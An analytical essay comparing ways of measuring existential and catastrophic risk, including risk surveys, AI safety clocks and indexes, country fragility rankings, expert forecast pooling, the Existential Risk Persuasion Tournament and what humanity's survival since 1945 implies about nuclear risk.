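The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos, surveys its network of officials, executives and academics every year. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest results. The forum received 1,564 responses between August and September 2025 and used 1,302 after discarding duplicates and responses completed in under two minutes. Respondents chose from a list of 33 risks the one they considered most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2026.

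When a World Economic Forum survey asked for the likeliest crisis of the year, 18 percent of respondents, about 234 people, chose "geoeconomic confrontation", in which states use trade and finance as weapons. Armed conflict involving at least one state, which includes civil wars, came second with 14 percent. These figures are shares of votes and could easily be misread as probabilities. Counting only first choices also loses information, since pandemics would score zero even if every respondent thought a pandemic was the second likeliest crisis.

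Respondents also rate how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the forum averages their answers. Someone who thinks a danger could kill ten million people and someone who thinks it could kill everyone might both choose 7, so the scale does not separate existential risks from smaller catastrophes. The survey question closest to existential risk is about the general outlook. Its five answers run from "calm", where the risk of global catastrophes is negligible, to "stormy", where global catastrophes are looming. Respondents decide for themselves how much risk counts as "moderate" or "elevated".

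Sandberg said of an earlier edition, as he did of the Clock, that it recorded how concerned people were and that the experts could be badly wrong in either direction. But the survey has one clear advantage over the Clock, because the forum publishes the questions, the number of people who answered each one and the arithmetic, so anyone can see what the figures represent.

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, borrowed the Bulletin's clock image for its *AI Safety Clock*, which concerns "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning AI systems that act without human oversight and could do significant harm. Its makers track how well AI reasons, how independently it acts, and how far it can affect the physical world, and set these against the progress of regulation. A proprietary dashboard collects material from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The makers combine this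 material with expert opinion but do not publish weights.

The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. In March, IMD (2026) moved it forward two minutes, to 18 minutes to midnight. The reasons included four major model releases in 25 days, the spread of AI agents in ordinary office software, and the Pentagon's pressure on AI companies to drop their restrictions on military use. The same half-year review covers job cuts at the payments company Block and how many humanoid robots Chinese firms had sold. These are evidence that AI is spreading, but they have much less to do with whether people could lose control of it.

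At the average pace of its first eighteen months, IMD's clock would reach midnight in about August 2028. IMD does not claim that anything would happen then, and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may have no tickets. Midnight on this clock is the point at which such AI could become dangerous, a milder meaning than on the Doomsday Clock. The two clocks' readings, 18 minutes and 85 seconds to midnight respectively, therefore do not show that the danger from AI is smaller than the danger from everything together. IMD's clock appears to measure how quickly AI is advancing and spreading, as reported in the news and judged by a small group of business academics.

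The economist Susana Campos-Martins's 2024 AI risk index uses the daily share prices of large American companies involved in AI, and no expert judgement. It registers an AI shock when many of these prices swing sharply at once and the rest of the stock market does not. The largest shocks coincide with company takeovers, new products, new versions of existing ones, and regulation.

This price-based measure is the most reliable of the AI measures, since anyone with the same prices and statistical model will get the same series, but it is also the furthest from measuring existential risk. Prices swing on good news as well as bad, so a successful product launch can count as a shock. Investors also have no financial reason to price in extinction, because no portfolio would pay out afterwards. A shareholder who believed that AI had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might sell in distress,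 or hold on because the other 95 percent looked very profitable.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies. Twice a year, the institute gives a panel of outside experts a file of evidence on each company. In the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

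One of the six areas, "existential safety", was the weakest across the industry, with a best grade of D+ and an F for six of the nine companies. It contains four of the 37 indicators, while information sharing has ten. The reviewers relied largely on public documents, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that only five companies had answered the institute's questionnaire. The other four (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the lowest scores. They may be careless, secretive or both, which is hard to determine from grades based mostly on disclosure.

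Even a perfectly accurate grade for conduct would measure only one part of the risk. A company with a C+ and the most powerful model in the world may be far more dangerous than a company with an F and a weak model. To measure danger, the index would need to combine conduct with capability, which it isn't designed to do. Readers also can't follow the industry by averaging the grades, because the set of graded companies changes between editions. The nine scores average 1.27 on a scale that tops out at 4.3, but the average would be 1.39 without Mistral, which had no grade in the previous edition.

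The index works well enough for its declared purpose, which is to pressure companies by making their practices comparable, and some of its findings belong in any serious assessment of AI risk. The 2026 edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. If the companies would have kept those promises, dropping them raised the risk, but estimating by how much requires a risk model.

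### A country's fragility and humanity's risk

The Global Catastrophic Risk Index has the most promising name of these measures and the most data. In the 2025/2026 edition, the Global Governance Forum scores 163 countries on eight pillars: governance, health, economic stability, gender inequality, environment, education, business conditions, and a mix of outside pressures covering population, technology and defence. Norway ranks as the least at risk, followed by Denmark, Sweden, Switzerland and Iceland. Yemen ranks as the most at risk, followed by Afghanistan, Haiti, South Sudan and Sudan.

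The indicators explain the ranking. The forum contrasts Bolivia, which has 13 doctors for every 10,000 people, with Uruguay, which has 46, and Niger, where 65 percent of children are enrolled in primary school, with Botswana, where 94 percent are. Other indicators include inflation, deaths from air pollution, the share of women in parliament and how well the courts settle commercial disputes. A country that does badly on these will probably suffer more than its neighbours when something goes wrong and find it harder to recover, so the ranking is believable as a measure of fragility.

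Existential risk depends on how likely the world is to suffer a catastrophe that no country survives. Two imaginary countries show how this differs from national risk. The fragile one has a 50 percent chance this century of a famine that kills a tenth of its people. The powerful one is rich and orderly, and has a 1 percent chance of starting a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth. A resident of the fragile country faces about a 6 percent chance of dying from one or the other, while a resident of the powerful country faces only 1 percent. An index of national risk should therefore rank the fragile country as riskier, even though the entire 1 percent existential risk comes from the powerful one.

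If foreign aid halved the chance of the famine, the fragile country's figure would fall from about 6 percent to about 3.5 percent. That would be a huge improvement for the people who live there, but it wouldn't change the existential risk.

Real countries do not divide so neatly, but much of the human-made danger does seem to come from countries that cope well with ordinary misfortunes. Nine states have nuclear weapons, Yemen not among them, and the United States and Russia own most of the warheads. The companies that the Future of Life Institute grades are American, Chinese and European. Fouchier's influenza experiments took place in Rotterdam. Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, calls the United States the "principal source of global risk" in its forecast for 2026, according to a summary by the World Academy of Art and Science. The forecast is about the breakdown of the international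 order, not extinction, but it does identify a source of danger, while a fragility ranking measures how vulnerable countries are to it.

The forum's choice of evidence widens the gap. It notes that air pollution shortens life expectancy 89 times as much as conflict and terrorism do, which may be true of the recent record. Nuclear war has not shortened life expectancy since 1945, and it would not affect such a comparison until it happened. Any index that weights dangers by the harm they have already done will rate an unprecedented catastrophe at zero.

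The forum also found that closed autocracies face nearly double the catastrophic risk of liberal democracies. Part of this result follows from the scoring method, because the governance pillar includes political stability and the rule of law. The finding also doesn't show whether autocracies are more dangerous to everyone else, which an index of existential risk would need to measure.

The forum would reply, fairly, that risks are "interconnected, interdependent, and compounding", and that shocks spread from fragile countries to their neighbours and trading partners. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, national weakness can affect whether a catastrophe that has already begun becomes global. A new disease may go unnoticed for longer where there are few doctors, and a war in a failing state can draw in nuclear powers. An index of existential risk could reasonably use some of the 109 indicators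 for that stage of a catastrophe.

An index of existential risk would have to choose its indicators with a different disaster in mind. Singapore scores 87 for settling commercial disputes, against 56 for Bangladesh, and the forum counts this as resilience. But Singapore imports nearly all its food. In a year without normal sunlight, exporters might keep their harvests for themselves, and good commercial courts would not replace the lost imports. INFORM Risk, which rates countries for humanitarian crises, has the same limitation as a guide to human extinction, although it was never offered as one.

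### A scale of responses

The colour scale by Turchin and Denkenberger comes closer than any of these to measuring existential risk. It rates dangers instead of countries or companies, and each colour stands for a range of probabilities of human extinction over the next hundred years. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which rates individual asteroids, but their scale rates a whole class of danger, so all asteroids together get one colour. Each colour also corresponds to a level of preventive action, taken from an earlier classification by the risk researcher Bruce Tonn and a colleague.

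| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Action it calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Under 0.00001% | None | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the first atomic bomb | Full-scale nuclear war |
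| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict regulation | Loss of control over AI |
| Purple | Imminent | The whole economy on a war footing | A larger version of the Cuban Missile Crisis |

In most of the bands, the highest probability is a hundred times the lowest. Turchin and Denkenberger chose wide bands because they think experts can rarely estimate these probabilities to better than a factor of ten, and because the right response is often the same across a wide range. A government would respond to a 5 percent chance of an asteroid impact in much the same way as to a 25 percent chance.

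The scale's bands are too wide to track a trend. The risk of extinction from nuclear war could fall from 9 percent to 0.2 percent, a factor of 45, and still be orange. Turchin and Denkenberger also colour the total risk red, and it would stay red if it fell from 90 percent to 11 percent.

The colour bands don't remove disagreement either. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance of a nuclear war that brings down civilisation at around 10 percent this century, and assume that a collapse of civilisation has a one-in-ten chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 1 percent, which is orange. But they also cite a climate scientist, Luke Oman, who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would kill everyone at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Using his figure instead of one in ten gives between 0.0001 and 0.001 percent, which makes nuclear war green, the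 same colour as asteroids. The results differ partly because a collapse could be permanent without killing everyone, and partly because survivors of the winter could die out later from other causes. The colour depends on how likely someone thinks those possibilities are, and there is no data on either.

Unusually, people can use the scale without assigning a probability. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that experts could agree to rate AI red because it is plainly a very serious danger, even though estimates of its likelihood range from impossible to inevitable. They also allow a danger to move up a colour when there is little time left to prevent it. In such cases the colour represents how much effort the experts think the danger deserves, rather than a range of probabilities.

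People who will never agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe may still agree that governments should regulate the technology strictly, and a shared colour would record that agreement. But the colour reflects the effort a danger deserves, which depends on more than its probability. The Sun's becoming a red giant is practically certain, yet it is rated white because it is so remote that nobody needs to do anything now. If engineers found a cheap and reliable way to keep AI under control, experts might call for a large programme to install it everywhere. If no method seemed to work, they might call for much less. The colour could therefore be higher when the danger was easier to remove.

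The reasoning is also circular if an official uses the colour to decide what to do. Experts who believe that AI calls for strict regulation rate it red, and the official then reads in the table that red dangers call for strict regulation. Someone who doubted the need for regulation would have no reason to accept the colour, and the experts could not defend it with a probability, because they adopted the colour to avoid giving one.

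## Expert and forecaster probabilities used as an index

The makers of an index could skip indicators, weights and colours and ask informed people for the probability itself. Every year they would ask a panel the same question, such as how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100, and publish the median answer. Each panellist would turn what they know about warheads, laboratories and AI into a probability. This method is cheap, and unlike the clocks and country rankings, it produces a probability. But the figure would track existential risk only as well as the panel's opinions did.

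### What the answers mean and how to pool them

A frequentist probability is the share of similar cases in which something happens, such as the 30 percent of patients a drug helps. A subjective probability is one person's degree of belief. Someone who thinks rain has a 20 percent chance should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. No set of similar cases exists for human extinction, so any estimate of the total risk is at least partly subjective.

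People can still reason well or badly with such beliefs, because Bayes' rule gives a correct way to revise them. They multiply their odds by how much likelier the new evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose one person starts at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming. The first moves to 18 percent and the second to 0.2 percent, so their estimates still differ by a factor of about 90. In most sciences, enough evidence eventually accumulates to outweigh such different starting points. Beard and colleagues point out that there is too little evidence about existential risk for that to happen.

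Whoever builds the index then has to pool the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01, 0.1, 2, 5 and 30 percent.

| Pooling rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 7.4% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 2% |
| Weighted mean | Use weights the experts earned on test questions, here 10, 40, 30, 20 and 0 percent | 1.6% |
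| Geometric mean of odds | Convert the answers to odds, multiply them, take the fifth root and convert back | 0.85% |

The highest result is almost nine times the lowest, although every row uses the same expert opinions. The mean depends mostly on the most worried expert, whose answer supplies 6 of the 7.4 percentage points. The median would stay at 2 percent even if that expert's answer rose to 90 percent. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers. If the most optimistic expert said one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, the result would fall to a tenth of its value, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

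An index could give more weight to better judges, but the methods for identifying them may not suit existential risk. In Roger Cooke's method, experts answer questions whose answers are known or soon will be, and their scores determine their weights. This has outperformed simple averages in several studies. Beard and colleagues doubt that it suits existential risk, because nobody knows how skill on checkable questions carries over to unprecedented catastrophes. In another scheme, experts answer the same question two years apart, and those who give the same answer get more weight. That would be perverse in an index, because an expert who noticed and reported a real change in the danger would lose weight.

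Beard and colleagues also mention that multiplying the median estimates for each step can give a different result from the median of the experts' own totals. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, and the chance that it then kills everyone. The first says 90 percent and 1 percent, the second 5 and 80, and the third 60 and 50. Multiplying the two medians, 60 and 50, gives a 30 percent chance of extinction. But the experts' own totals are 0.9, 4 and 30 percent, with a median of 4. A panel that estimated each step separately could therefore produce a total that most of its members disagree with.

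### How researchers rate the methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims and graded ten methods on four criteria, from very low to high. They call the grades informal.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
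| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
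| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network is a similar diagram in which the failures can depend on one another. The plain survey, which the simplest index would use, ranks in the middle of the methods compared. Beard and colleagues want more structured discussion, especially about AI. In its best-known form, the Delphi technique, experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their answers.

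About 45 percent of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion not tied to any specific model or data.

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), the risk analyst Seth Baum replied that Beard and colleagues had set their threshold at the collapse of civilisation, but most of the studies they reviewed do not estimate the chance of reaching it. They estimate only the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war, and so do not give probabilities of existential catastrophe. This is a serious objection to treating the 67 claims as one body of evidence, and it means that a panel should answer questions about outcomes.

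Baum also noticed that the better methods in the table are harder to use, and concluded that good risk analysis has no shortcuts. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off but maintained that researchers could easily improve both quality and ease of use. Their review gives them some support. Weighted opinions, for example, are hard to collect and still get poor grades, so more effort doesn't guarantee better results. Some improvements also take very little effort. Most people can learn in a few hours to state reliably how unsure they are, but few of those who published estimates mentioned any such training or gave a range. Beard and colleagues attribute this to researchers' worry that admitting uncertainty may make them look less credible.

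### One person's figures, four years apart

Toby Ord's estimates from 2020 are the ones people cite most. In a talk in February 2024, Ord went back over four of them.

| Danger | Existential risk over 100 years, 2020 | Change by 2024 | Some of Ord's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | Lower emissions than feared, and extreme warming less likely |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | War in Ukraine, a likely arms race, and the loss of a donor that gave 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace |
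| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed | A poor response to Covid, but vaccines within a year |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed | A race between the largest companies, but governments taking the danger seriously |

Ord gave no new numbers. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. An index made of his figures would therefore have stood at one in six in both years, although he believed that two of the risks in it had changed. Finer rounding would hardly have changed the total. Doubling his nuclear figure, for example, would have raised it from 16.67 to 16.75 percent. The total depends mostly on pandemics and AI, where he saw many changes but no clear direction.

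None of this counts against Ord, because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, he offered the figures only to show the right order of magnitude. But we can't tell from such rough figures whether a danger has grown by half.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect such probabilities from many people took place between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 forecasters, made up of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years). Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

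The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged expert and superforecaster teams, and in the fourth each team looked at the forecasts of other teams. Participants gave reasons throughout and wrote more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions.

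Paying people for accuracy is easy when a question resolves in two years. The institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, under a scoring rule designed to reward honest and accurate forecasts. A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone to work harder in 2022, so for distant questions the institute also asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger and his colleagues had tested this idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that could soon be checked. People whose pay depended on matching superforecasters did about as well as people whose pay depended on the truth, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

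That is encouraging, but the scheme worked because superforecasters are good at such questions. If they share a mistake about extinction, the scheme pays everyone to repeat that mistake. The headline results come from the forecasts without incentives. Participants could also win cash for the explanations their teammates judged most useful.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and Karger gave the rest to Rodriguez and Harris. For AI and nuclear war, the "experts" are specialists in the relevant danger. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

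| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | About the same |

The last row is the most informative. The two groups agreed on asteroids and eruptions, where there is a physical record to work from, but differed by a factor of seven or eight on risks without such a record. If experts simply exaggerated small probabilities, they should have done so for asteroids and eruptions too.

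Over four months of argument, the specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6 percent to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 percent to 0.38 percent. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger put little weight even on this narrowing, because AI was in the news at the time and participants had influenced one another, which makes the usual tests of significance unreliable.

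Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the stalemate puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were trying to confirm what they already thought. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where they might soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried others were.

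Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format as well. They argued through written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for a reply. But the format cannot fully explain the disagreement. In a later project, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI alone, and the worried group stayed near 25 percent for AI catastrophe by 2100 while the sceptics stayed near 0.1 percent. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous is about when, so an index's time horizon would largely determine how divided its panel appeared.

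Neither superforecasters nor experts are clearly the better source for an index. Superforecasters have the better record on ordinary questions, but Beard and colleagues note that their advantage shrinks considerably for forecasts more than a year ahead. Experts know more about fast-moving technology, but may have entered their fields because they were already alarmed. On the short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

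Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a representative sample. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were plainly wrong. Karger warns against averaging the two groups' estimates, since the true probability may lie outside the range between them. He suggests checking whether a decision changes depending on which group's figure is used.

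The index's construct validity is also uncertain. People who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war as well. They may have believed, reasonably, that the world is fragile in ways that make every danger worse, or they may have been pessimistic by temperament. Karger says the data cannot separate these explanations, so part of any movement in the index could reflect a change in the respondents' mood.

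### Why the answers differ so widely

Individual forecasts differ far more than the medians do. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by the end of 2030 was 0.0001 percent. One of them had first answered 21.9 percent, and the lowest recorded answer was zero. In a group of 80, that one high answer would raise the mean to at least 0.27 percent, more than 2,000 times the median, while the zero would make the geometric mean of odds zero. The choice of pooling rule changed the result by a factor of nine in the invented example, and it can change it far more with real forecasts.

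*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, cites a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a ten-billion-fold difference. This range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because one extreme answer at each end is enough to produce it. The range still needs explaining, and titotal offers eight guesses.

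People estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe have to make up at least part of the number, and the data they do have comes from events that are much too small. For example, extending a power law from the deaths in some 13,000 terrorist attacks to the death of the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. If the trend curved down very slightly beyond the data, the chance would be at least a thousand times lower. Common sense doesn't set limits on the estimate either. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion or so, but a small probability can be almost any size.

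Estimates differ even more when forecasters multiply the probabilities of several steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming six hurdles with an even chance at each. Silver probably treated the hurdles as more independent than they were. Even without that mistake, differences at each step compound. Someone who gives each of six steps a 30 percent chance gets 0.07 percent, while someone who gives each a 70 percent chance gets 12 percent, about 160 times more.

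Other causes lie in the respondents themselves. Titotal describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, wanting to be humble, puts the chance of a huge Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years at 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. He has confused being unsure of a number with thinking that the number is large. Titotal also lists biases such as overrating dangers seen in films, and groupthink, in which a prominent thinker's guess becomes the respectable answer. Groupthink would bring a community's estimates closer together while leaving them all wrong, so agreement on a panel is weak evidence of accuracy.

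An experiment supports the remaining cause, anchoring. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely extinction was by 2100, and their median answer was 5 percent, or 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Later it asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "1 in X", after showing them the odds of some unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning. This time the median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5 percent, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

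It isn't clear which answers are better. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people picked the lowest number still on it, which suggests they meant only "very unlikely". But examples can help. Luisa Rodriguez guessed during her interview with Karger that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the lightning figure, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of roughly 1 in 50,000.

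As of that interview, nobody had tested the two wordings on experts or superforecasters. One of the institute's staff expects the effect on them to be weaker, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that one a thousand times weaker would still change the figure several hundredfold.

### Asking again every year

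If a question's wording inflates every answer by the same factor, repeated surveys can still show a trend, as long as the question and the panel stay the same. Both stay roughly the same in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has recorded economists' expectations since the 1960s. Karger cites such surveys as his model. But the tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so it provides only one careful measurement rather than a series.

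Separate surveys can't fill the gap. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median probability of 2 percent for extinction by 2100 from an engineered pandemic. The superforecasters' figure in 2022 was 0.01 percent, 200 times lower, but the two groups had little in common.

Forecasts are even harder to compare when both the question and the forecasters differ. Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no earlier catastrophe, while the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13 percent. A takeover would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, so some of the gap may come from the question and some from the forecasters, but how much comes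 from each is unknown.

Two projects come closer to producing a series of estimates over time. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions a standing group. The panel covers only AI, so it could supply one component of an index but not the total. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, users can update their forecasts of human extinction by 2100 at any time.

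Users maximise their score on the Metaculus question by answering zero, because they can collect points in 2101 only if humanity has survived. The platform asks them to forecast in good faith instead. The figure will also drift down as the fixed end date approaches, even if the yearly hazard stays the same. Beard and colleagues add that on prediction markets, people who know little tend to assume the existing price is right, which would make such a figure slow to reflect real change.

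A standing panel avoids some of these problems but loses members. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the tournament's experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters. The median limits the effect of extreme answers, but on a divided panel a few departures can change it greatly. If 51 sceptics say 0.1 percent and 50 worried people say 25 percent, the median is 0.1 percent. If two sceptics quit, it becomes 25 percent, though no one has changed their mind. The mean would rise only from 12.4 to 12.7 percent.

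When products disappear from shops, price statisticians compare only the products on sale in both periods. A panel could likewise report only the change among people who answered both times. This would fix the example above, where the change among those people is zero. The method would fail if people left because their views had shifted, as when a researcher becomes alarmed and leaves to work on the problem.

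Panellists could also say in advance how they would respond to particular events. The superforecasters said in 2022 that their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 would more than quadruple if they knew that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the economy as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. This would raise it from 0.38 percent to more than 1.5 percent, or over half the specialists' 3 percent. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of such AI arriving by 2070 was only 13 percent. Anyone who now expects such AI by 2070 can't cite 0.38 percent as the superforecasters' estimate for that case.

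## What humanity's survival so far can show

Sceptics can argue against high estimates without relying on forecasters. They reason that people have warned of nuclear annihilation since 1945 and humanity is still here, so the warnings were exaggerated. If this reasoning worked, researchers could also test an index easily by publishing its figure, waiting, and marking down any high reading that no catastrophe followed.

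The argument has three premises. The first is that the warnings implied a risk so high that survival would be surprising. The second is that the danger has stayed much the same, since otherwise past survival is little evidence of the present risk. The third is that a catastrophe would have left somebody to notice it. If it would have left nobody, everyone who looks at the record will find no such catastrophe, however great the risk was.

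### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Anders Sandberg tested the argument with a calculation in The Conversation. He compared each year to a roll of a die that may be loaded. Many rolls without a six are evidence about how likely a six is, and each year without a nuclear war is likewise evidence about the yearly risk, p.

If p never changes, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Sandberg supposed that in 1945 people might have been open to almost any risk. His figures match a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that p lies below any value x as

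1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹

and the average value of p as 1/(n + 2). For the 70 years to 2015, the average is 1/72, or 1.4 percent a year. Setting the formula to 2.5 and then 97.5 percent gives a 95 percent interval from 0.036 to 5.1 percent. With 81 quiet years, to 2026, the average is 1/83, or 1.2 percent, and the interval runs from 0.031 to 4.4 percent. Eleven more years of peace lowered the estimate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

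The uniform prior is an odd description of what anyone believed, because it implies an average risk of 50 percent a year and only one chance in a hundred that the risk was below 1 percent. Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues that quiet years should lower the estimate modestly, and by more for someone who was less sure to begin with. Suppose two people both started at 1 percent, one loosely, as if from one war in 100 years of experience, and the other firmly, as if from ten wars in 1,000 years. After 81 quiet years, the first person's estimate should fall to 1 in 181, or 0.55 percent, and the second's to 10 in 1,081, or 0.93 percent.

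A way to avoid choosing a prior is to ask how well each possible risk fits the record.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

The sceptic is right that humanity's survival refutes an estimate of 10 percent risk in every year since 1945. At 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving this long was about 44 percent, so survival does not refute that estimate. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance was about 92 percent, so the record favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by about 2 to 1. For the record to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, which is still a modest standard of proof, humanity would have to survive for about 330 years after 1945, until the 2270s.

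Checking whether a policy has worked takes longer. If a treaty might have cut the annual risk of war from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, each year without war raises the odds that it did by only half a percent. At that rate, the odds take about 600 years to reach 20 to 1. Even if the treaty had worked, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be only 5 percent. An annual index would publish about 600 readings over the same period, any of which could change by more than the treaty had changed the risk.

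Survival is even weaker evidence about extinction, because the competing estimates are lower. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and experts put it at 6 percent. If humanity reaches 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate by only 99 to 94, or about 1.05 to 1.

The assumption that the risk has been constant is also doubtful. A constant risk of 1 percent a year gives a 44 percent chance of 81 years without a catastrophe. A risk of 2 percent a year for 40 years, followed by 41 years of no risk, gives a 45 percent chance. The record therefore constrains estimates of the total risk over the period, but it cannot show whether the danger ended with the Cold War or is as great as ever.

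Sandberg made much the same criticism of his own number. He warned that 1.4 percent "sounds very exact" but depends on several suspect assumptions, at least one of which is probably wrong. He also warned that the risks are clearly changing. He thought it might be better to call the risk "unacceptably high" and admit the uncertainty. Close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis can improve the estimate, though he expected even the best analysis of them to be limited.

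### The longer record of natural dangers

Humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for as long as the species has existed. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this long record to estimate an upper limit on the total risk of extinction from natural causes.

At a constant extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in 500 million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues calculated the extinction rates that would have given humanity a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, and both rates depend on when the record starts.

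| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate giving a one-in-ten chance | Rate giving a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
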